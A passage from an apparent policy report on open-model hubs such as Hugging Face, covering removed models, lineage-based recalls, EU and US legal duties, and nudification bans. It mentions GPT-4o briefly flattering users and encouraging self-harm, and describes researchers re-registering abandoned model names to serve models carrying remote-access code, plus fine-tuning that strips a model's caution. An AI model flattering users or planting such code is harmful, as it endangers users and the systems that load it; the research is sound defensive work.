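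To find those models, a hub would need to know which base models were trained on the index and which derivatives came from them. Someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on their own drawings would have no reason to list LAION as a dataset, so only the lineage tag would connect their model to LAION.

### When Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared

In late August 2024, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Stanford had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit images, and a Berkeley researcher had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer actively maintained, so it isn't clear how much the training data influenced the decision.

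The removal broke even software that didn't need to download the model. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, could load a fine-tune from a single file on the user's computer. Because that file held only weights, the library fetched a small file of settings for arranging them from Runway's page. Once the page was gone, loading failed for anyone who hadn't saved a copy of the settings. Users could work around this by pointing the program to another model with the same design.

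Users had to tell each other that Runway's Stable Diffusion v1-5 had been taken down. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, posted on the page of a model that depended on it, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told others to use something else. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 thought the error meant that they hadn't accepted the licence, and asked for access. The confusion is understandable, because outsiders also get a "not found" error when an owner makes a repository private, as Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* explains.

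Other users directed aki0327 to a re-upload of the same model. flishh uploaded another copy, whose *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* states that it has no connection with Runway. These copies got people's software working again but kept in circulation a model that Thiel wanted withdrawn. Users who saw only an error page couldn't have known there was a reason to hesitate before using a copy.

The same thing happened in late 2025, when Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2 models became unavailable. In *ControlNetModel.from_single_file problem*, a user's program read a local file but then failed because it couldn't fetch the settings from Stability AI's page. In *Repository Not Found for url*, a student couldn't complete an optional course exercise.

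A hub could prevent much of this by leaving a notice at the old address that gives the date and reason for the removal, names a replacement if a suitable one exists, and lists the declared descendants. If the model was lawful, the hub could also ask to keep its settings file, which is only a few kilobytes. These steps wouldn't help people who need the weights, such as anyone with an adapter for the missing model, or safety checks that need the base model. Ogawa and colleagues mention a method for detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) that works less well without the base model's weights.

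### Deleted names that strangers can register

A user who gets an error knows that something is wrong. It is more dangerous when the old name still works but leads to somebody else's model.

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. The new owner could then publish a different model at the old address, and programs that loaded the model by name would fetch the replacement.

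Renaming can hide the fact that a parent model has moved. Suppose a software company buys a smaller one and moves the smaller company's models to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so customers' programs keep working and nobody updates them. If the buyer then deletes the old account and a stranger registers the name, the redirect stops, and the same programs start loading the stranger's files.

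Saraf and Balassiano tested whether attackers could exploit abandoned model names on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. They registered abandoned names of models the services still offered and uploaded replacements containing code for remote access. On both services, the code gave them access to the environment running the model, and they then removed it. They also found thousands of public code repositories that relied on names that could be re-registered, though this doesn't show that criminals had used any of them.

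After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared, and it now blocks deployment of those models. Saraf and Balassiano describe no comparable change at Microsoft or Hugging Face, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained.

Hugging Face had known about a version of the problem since 2023. Legit Security, another security company, had taken over "sberbank-ai", the former name of an account whose models had more than 250,000 downloads. Hugging Face said it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models, according to The Information. It hadn't retired this one, and blocklisted the name by hand after the report. It is unclear whether Hugging Face has since fixed the problem.

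The simplest solution is never to release a name that has hosted a public model. A few people would have to choose another name, which seems a minor inconvenience. If that is too strict, the hub could check its traffic and release a name only after its old models have gone a year without requests.

GitHub has a similar weakness, since reusing a renamed repository's old name breaks the redirect. But according to *Renaming a repository*, GitHub doesn't redirect calls to actions, which are reusable steps in automated workflows, so workflows that use the old name fail with an error. This is less convenient than a redirect, but a developer who sees the error can update the name before a stranger takes the old one.

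### A recall through a family of 147 models

Imagine a family of 147 models, the size of the Granite family described earlier. The base model has 18 children, and only two of them, A and B, have descendants. A has 100 and B has 28. Someone finds a fault in the base model, and the hub follows the lineage tags to warn people who use the other 146 models.

If each tag has a 30% chance of being missing, the hub can reach a child of the base model 70% of the time. To reach a grandchild, it needs two tags in a row, so the chance falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%:

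| Steps from the base model | Models | Chance that every tag is present | Models reached on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 70% | 12.6 |
| 2 | 60 | 49% | 29.4 |
| 3 | 48 | 34% | 16.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 24% | 4.8 |
| Total | 146 | – | 63.3 |

The hub therefore reaches only 43% of the derivatives, even though 70% of the tags are present.

Which tags are missing matters more than how many. If the only missing tag belongs to a model without children, the hub still reaches 145 models. If it is A's, the hub reaches 45, because it can't reach A or A's 100 descendants, whose own tags, even if correct, lead only as far as A. When 30% of the other tags are missing, the hub reaches 80 models on average if A has its tag and 23 if it doesn't.

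The hub can restore the whole branch by comparing A's weights with the base model's, but it first has to find A among all its untagged models of the same shape. If there are 5,000 of these and each comparison takes two minutes, the search would take one computer about a week. In an emergency, the hub should start with the untagged models that have the most declared descendants, which would put A near the front of the queue.

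The hub could also test the descendants for the fault before warning their users. At the earlier price of about 80 cents per model, running the full safety test on all 146 would cost around $117. If the flaw is urgent, the hub should warn users first, then withdraw the warning for models that pass.

Even a complete list of affected models does not identify the people who use them. The hub can email uploaders and, without their permission, put a notice on each model's page. If a model is gated, its uploader can also email everyone who has requested access. For other models, the loading software could print a warning the next time it contacts the hub. None of this would reach a clinic that downloaded a model two years ago and runs it offline. To reach more of these users, the hub could offer a safety mailing list at download that covers the model and all its known ancestors.

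### What carries over from software

Software developers have an established way to spread such warnings. A publicly known flaw gets an identifier, usually a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. An advisory lists the affected versions and the first corrected one, and programs can automatically check a company's software against it.

Warning users already works for the code that loads models. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, reports that Nvidia issued CVE-2025-23304 for a serious flaw in NeMo, its toolkit for building models, and fixed it in version 2.3.2. NeMo users only have to check their version number and update.

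Weights could have identifiers and advisories too. An advisory could name the exact files that contain the fault, and the hub could show the advisory on the page of every known descendant. But the advisory couldn't list the affected descendants as confidently, because fine-tuning may have weakened the fault or made it worse.

The bigger difference is in the repair. Updating a software component usually corrects every program that uses it, but a corrected parent leaves its existing derivatives unchanged:

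| Derivative | What its uploader has to do |
|---|---|
| Quantized copy | Convert the corrected parent, which takes minutes |
| Adapter | Test it on the corrected parent, and retrain it if it works badly |
| Fine-tune | Repeat the training, which requires the original data |
| Merge | Wait for corrected versions of the models that went into it, then merge them again |

Repeating the training would take the Lisbon lawyer about 20 minutes of chip time and another day of testing. If the lawyer has lost the questions or abandoned the model, nobody else can easily repeat the training. Corrections also have to pass down the tree one generation at a time. If each uploader has an even chance of redoing their model, a derivative four steps from the base model has about a 6% chance of getting the correction.

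Developers of closed models can act faster than developers of open ones when a model proves faulty. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside tests found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because it can't control existing copies.

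Pinning carries over to models almost unchanged. A developer who pins a model specifies the exact revision to load, not just the name. According to Legit Security, Hugging Face recommends pinning because the download then fails if a stranger takes over the name. Pinning also keeps out well-meant changes that would break an application, but it keeps out corrections too, so the developer has to follow the model's advisories. Because a pinned model can still disappear, a company that depends on one should keep its own copy.

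Many people are probably not this careful. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 56,359 mentions of closed models in research papers and found that only 14% specified an exact version. The figure doesn't cover software that loads models from a hub, but researchers have a strong reason to be precise because others need to repeat their work.

Hubs could also require notice before a planned deletion. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI gives six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and Anthropic gives 60 days, though notice for preview models can be as short as two weeks. A hobbyist shouldn't have to maintain a model for six months, but if it has dozens of descendants, the hub could ask the owner to wait 30 days before deleting it so the hub can alert the descendants' uploaders, unless the files are illegal or dangerous.

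Deciding when to warn users is harder for security flaws. Software developers often keep a flaw secret until they have a fix, but a hub that privately warns the uploaders of 146 derivatives can't expect all of them to keep quiet. It would be better to publish a general description of the flaw early and give the working attack prompts only to people who need them for testing.

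## Legal duties of hubs and of people who modify models

Hubs that warn users of models derived from a faulty one mostly do so voluntarily, and much of what uploaders disclose is also voluntary. As of December 2026, someone who fine-tunes a model for an honest purpose and shares it has almost no duties under the EU's AI Act, and a hub mainly has to act once somebody complains. The rules against misuse are stricter and apply regardless of how much training went into a model.

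### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it and offers it on the EU market. According to the European Commission, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider of a model with public weights and a free licence normally has only the last two duties.

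Someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model can also become a provider. Under the European Commission's July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the change must make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must have used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*).

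The 8-billion-parameter model that the Lisbon lawyer fine-tuned shows how high that line is:

| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| The line for modifiers | One third of that | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| The lawyer's fine-tune | 6 × 8 billion weights × 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |

The lawyer's training is below the threshold by a factor of 500,000. To cross it, they would need to train on 5 trillion tokens, which would take about 167,000 hours on an H100 and cost some $330,000. Quantizing or merging models uses almost none of the compute that the threshold allows.

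Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the parent model's figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the parent is one of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is almost 70,000 times the compute the lawyer would use.

The one-third test still appears to be in use. The guidelines were on the Commission's website in May 2026, and that July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act and confirmed that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

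Lawyers and journalists have described the line slightly differently. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says the Commission will assess the significance of a modification case by case, and will generally presume significance above one third. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* says modifiers come under the rules only if they exceed one third. The difference matters when a modification uses little compute but gives a model a dangerous new ability. The case-by-case reading would let the Commission pursue such a modification, and it fits better with the guidelines, which call the test indicative.

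Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that for the few modifiers who cross the threshold, the duties cover only the modification. They would have to document their own data and training but not the parent model's. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

A long chain of modifications could exceed the one-third threshold in total without any single modifier coming near it. For example, if five people in turn each add a tenth of the original training compute, the additions total half the original compute.

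### Whether to leave small modifiers out

These rules cover a few hundred models. The Stack reported in 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and another 126 that might have been. Hugging Face has more than three million models, and nearly all their uploaders can ignore the general-purpose rules, so they don't have to name a parent model, describe their data or repeat a safety test. The clinic could publish its medical fine-tune without mentioning the parent or the exam questions.

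There are good reasons not to impose the full duties on people who lightly fine-tune models. If each of the hub's roughly 2,500 daily uploads needed one day of paperwork, each day's uploads would require about 2,500 working days. Many uploaders use pseudonyms and live outside the EU, so a regulator would struggle to enforce the rules, and those who complied would mostly be the careful ones. A copyright policy and a training summary also wouldn't have revealed that the clinic's model had lost its caution.

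The case against the threshold is that compute is a poor measure of how a modification affects a model's safety. In the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples made one model answer most harmful requests. A modification that small falls below the threshold, so nobody has a duty to describe the changed weights that people are running.

The threshold seems sensible for the duties it controls. The lack of any duty to name the parent model is harder to defend, because naming it would take uploaders almost no effort.

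Under other parts of the AI Act, anyone who builds a model into a product for a high-risk use, such as deciding on loans, becomes responsible for that product. Under the July 2026 amendments, the provider of the original system has to share documentation, known faults and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of components for high-risk products normally need a written agreement with the maker, but people who publish components under a free licence don't, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A bank that builds a loan tool from a hobbyist's adapter may therefore carry most of the legal burden with little help from the hobbyist. Most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

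### What the Digital Services Act requires of a hub

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. It protects a hosting service from liability for illegal material that users upload, as long as the service doesn't know about the material or removes it quickly once it does. The DSA also bars governments from requiring a host to monitor everything it stores.

The DSA defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity such as a sale. This is broad enough to include a file of weights. For the fraud model, the procedure would go roughly like this:

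1. The bank sends the hub a notice with the model's exact address, its reasons, a name and email address, and a statement of good faith.
2. The hub confirms receipt, makes a decision without undue delay and tells the bank.
3. If the hub removes the model or makes it less visible, it gives the seller its reasons, including the facts, the rule and whether software made the decision.
4. Either side can complain to the hub free of charge for at least six months, and the hub can't leave the complaint entirely to software.
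5. Either side can also go to a certified dispute body, whose decision isn't binding, or to court.

The steps suit photographs better than model weights. A notice proves that a host knew about illegal content only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A bare claim that the model writes fraudulent messages proves little, so the bank should include the prompts it used, the model's answers and any advertisement aimed at fraudsters.

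A notice also covers only one address. If the seller has uploaded five copies under other names, the bank has to find all five. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* that a national court may order a host to remove identical copies of an illegal post. A hub could comply with such an order for exact copies of a model by matching hashes, but it's unclear how far an order could extend to quantized copies or merges.

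The requirement to give reasons also covers demotion. If Hugging Face unranks a model for breaking its policy, it owes the uploader an explanation.

Some of a hub's duties depend on its size. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover have to accept notices and give reasons, but they don't need a complaints system or a yearly transparency report. Hugging Face is almost certainly too big for that exemption. The heaviest duties, including yearly risk assessments and outside audits, start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face distributes most of the world's open models, but it is probably below that threshold and so doesn't have to assess the risks of distributing them. It has 18 million registered users worldwide, although the DSA also counts visitors without an account.

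### Notices under US law

In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from most claims over what their users post. The exceptions include federal crimes and copyright. It is less clear whether the protection covers a picture that an app generates on the hub's own computers, because the user didn't upload it.

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright owner can send a host a notice that identifies the work and the infringing file. To keep its protection from copyright liability, the host must remove the file promptly and have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. The procedure applies to any stored file, including model weights, and a cautious host will often remove the file without judging the claim.

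Whether the weights infringe copyright is a separate question, and the answer depends on who complains. A developer's claim that someone copied its model depends on whether copyright protects weights at all, which is doubtful in the US. An author's or photographer's claim depends on whether the weights contain a copy of their work. Two European courts reached different results on this second issue in November 2025. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion wasn't an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because its weights didn't store them. The models and facts differed, and neither court was the highest in its country. A takedown notice has a stronger basis when the file is a dataset that contains the photographs themselves.

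The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images shared without the depicted person's consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. If a hub counts as such a platform, the Act would probably cover these images in a model page's samples or an app's public gallery, but not the model that made them. A woman could therefore have sample images of herself removed within two days while the adapter trained on her face stays available.

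### Bans on nudification tools

Nudification tools turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

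A provider can break the ban by offering a system intended for such images. It can also break the ban by offering a general system that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produces such images without significant technical modification. The image-editing apps whose models failed the AI Forensics tests would be hard to defend unless their developers add filters and respond to reports of misuse.

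The amending regulation allows systems that make lawful intimate images, but they must be distributed in a way that makes it possible to collect and prove the depicted person's consent. Hugging Face's current gate wouldn't be enough, because it records only what the downloader agrees to.

This ban applies to a derivative however small the modification, so even an adapter that uses a millionth of the parent's compute would be covered. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) explains that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as a new development. A free licence is no defence, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems excludes systems covered by its bans (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

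The ban applies to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as only one component of a system. An app with a button for uploading a photograph is clearly a system, but a bare file of weights may not be. It is also unclear whether loading an 80-megabyte adapter counts as a significant technical modification of the base model. If it does, the base model's developer is probably not responsible, and the adapter's maker is. Even then, the Act covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free, so it might not apply to a hobbyist. Its rules for users likewise exclude purely personal, non-professional use, although national criminal law may still apply.

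The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Hubs would benefit if the final version stated when a downloadable adapter counts as a system.

The hub normally isn't the provider of an app that a user uploads. Its duties come mostly from the DSA, because an app that is illegal for anyone to offer is illegal content, and the hub must make a decision when it receives a notice about one. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, but no model hubs, how they keep such apps off their services.

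The UK has gone further towards banning models themselves. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, made it an offence to possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. The definition of an image generator includes electronic data, so the offence covers a file of weights even without an app. In December 2025, ministers also announced a ban on creating and supplying nudification tools. A hub with British users needs to check which of these offences have since come into force.

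| Law | Model files | Apps | Images | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, if illegal | Yes, if illegal | Yes, if illegal | In full since February 2024 |
| EU AI Act ban | Unclear for a bare file | Yes | No, only the systems that make them | Since 2 December 2026 |
| US copyright notices | Yes, but infringement is disputed | Yes, for copied code or media | Yes | Since 1998 |
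| US Take It Down Act | No | Only pictures they publish | Yes | Removal duty since May 2026 |
| UK measures on image tools | Yes, for generators of child abuse images | Yes | Covered by other laws | Bill introduced in 2025; nudification ban announced that December |

It is too early to judge the EU ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported a day after the ban took effect that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, with limited resources. Germany's Federal Network Agency has received a little over 40 new posts for all its tasks under the AI Act, according to Köver.

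Some digital rights groups object to how the ban came about. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) calls it rushed and argues that the EU should have used the Act's existing procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. EDRi also notes that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits.

### Official reactions to the apps on Hugging Face

AI Forensics published its audit on 28 July 2026, more than four months before the EU ban took effect. Two days later, Senator Maggie Hassan, ranking member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), sent a list of questions to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. Hassan wanted to know:

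- what review an image-editing app went through before it became public;
- how many apps the company had found that could make such images, and how many it had removed;
- which technical limits prevented it from filtering prompts or scanning pictures;
- how responsibility was divided between the hub, the app's operator, the model's developer and any outside service;
- how a person in a fake image could report the tool that made it.

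The question about responsibility is the most useful for future rules, because US law gives no clear answer to it. The question about technical limits was a response to Hugging Face's reported position that it couldn't filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform. It is plausible that the company can't do this for every app, since an app can run almost any code and send its work to an outside service. But that is a weaker reason not to filter the most popular image editors, which the hub can identify from their labels and likes. The company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards and said it was working on it.

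Hassan asked for answers by 20 August. A senator in the minority party can't compel a company to reply, and a reply needn't be public.

France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, Arcom and Pharos, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). Arcom regulates online platforms, and Pharos is the police service that receives reports of illegal content online. Arcom may matter most here, because national regulators supervise platforms below the 45-million-user threshold and Hugging Face has an office in Paris.

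The Commission told reporters that it was examining the findings and pointed to the DSA and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). This is not a formal proceeding, and none against Hugging Face over the audit seems to have become public by early December.

### Proposals for new duties

Hassan's letter cites a 2025 article by the legal scholars Bao Kham Chau and George He, who compare the companies that control generative AI's infrastructure to landlords. They argue that such companies should take reasonable steps once they learn of harmful activity. The DSA already requires something close to this for illegal content, but their proposed duty could also apply when a hub learns that a whole category of apps lacks filters.

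Toh and Jain would go much further and have regulators decide who may obtain which models, using three tiers. Anyone could download models meant for learning, even anonymously. More capable models for research and development could require registration, proof of identity and a gated download. The most capable models would be available only to vetted organisations, and their weights would not be public. A model's tier would depend on its abilities, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest of these results would decide the tier. Regulators would also check whether a model has provenance records and whether its safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them.

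The proposal would be hard to apply to derivatives because no regulator could assess every new upload. Most would have to inherit their parent model's tier, which again depends on uploaders naming the parent. Toh and Jain accept that tiers wouldn't eliminate misuse.

More modest duties would build on what hubs already have:

| Possible duty | Harm it addresses | Likely cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
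| Ask every uploader for the parent and keep the answer | Provenance | Under a minute per upload | Some answers will be false |
| Report each year on complaints, removals and copies found | All three, indirectly | Some staff time | Totals don't show whether decisions were right |
| Test models above a download threshold | Volume | $110,000 to test the 44,000 most popular | Misses harmful models with few users |
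| Filter image apps that run on the hub's computers | Misuse | Depends on traffic | Doesn't affect downloaded models |

The cost of testing would depend largely on the threshold for requiring it. By Hugging Face's summer count, a threshold of 200 downloads would cover about 426,000 models. Testing them all would cost about $1.1 million at the earlier average of $2.50 per model. Hugging Face could afford that, but a university or a volunteer group that runs a small hub perhaps could not. The law could exempt small hosts, as the DSA does, or let them rely on a test that another hub has run on the same files.

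The EU already requires larger hosts to publish transparency reports, but readers learn little about models from a general count of removals. A more useful report would show how many complaints concerned weights, apps or pictures, how long each kind took to handle, and how often the hub looked for copies and descendants.

Free speech is a more serious objection to removal duties than to record-keeping duties. A US appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the constitution protects computer source code as speech, but courts have not settled whether it also protects model weights, which no person writes. Even without constitutional protection, a host that can be fined for keeping a bad model but not for deleting a good one will tend to delete both. Köver reports a related warning from AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, that making developers liable for every conceivable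 misuse by others would paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. A duty to test and disclose carries less of this risk, because the model stays online.

Strict rules could also push uploaders to hosts that don't moderate at all. The movement of thousands of banned models from Civitai to Hugging Face shows how quickly such a move can happen. But uploaders who leave a large hub lose its search, its audience and its free computing. That loss matters little to a fraudster who sends buyers a direct link, but it matters much more to a hobbyist, who would have hardly any reason to leave if the only new duty were to name the parent model.
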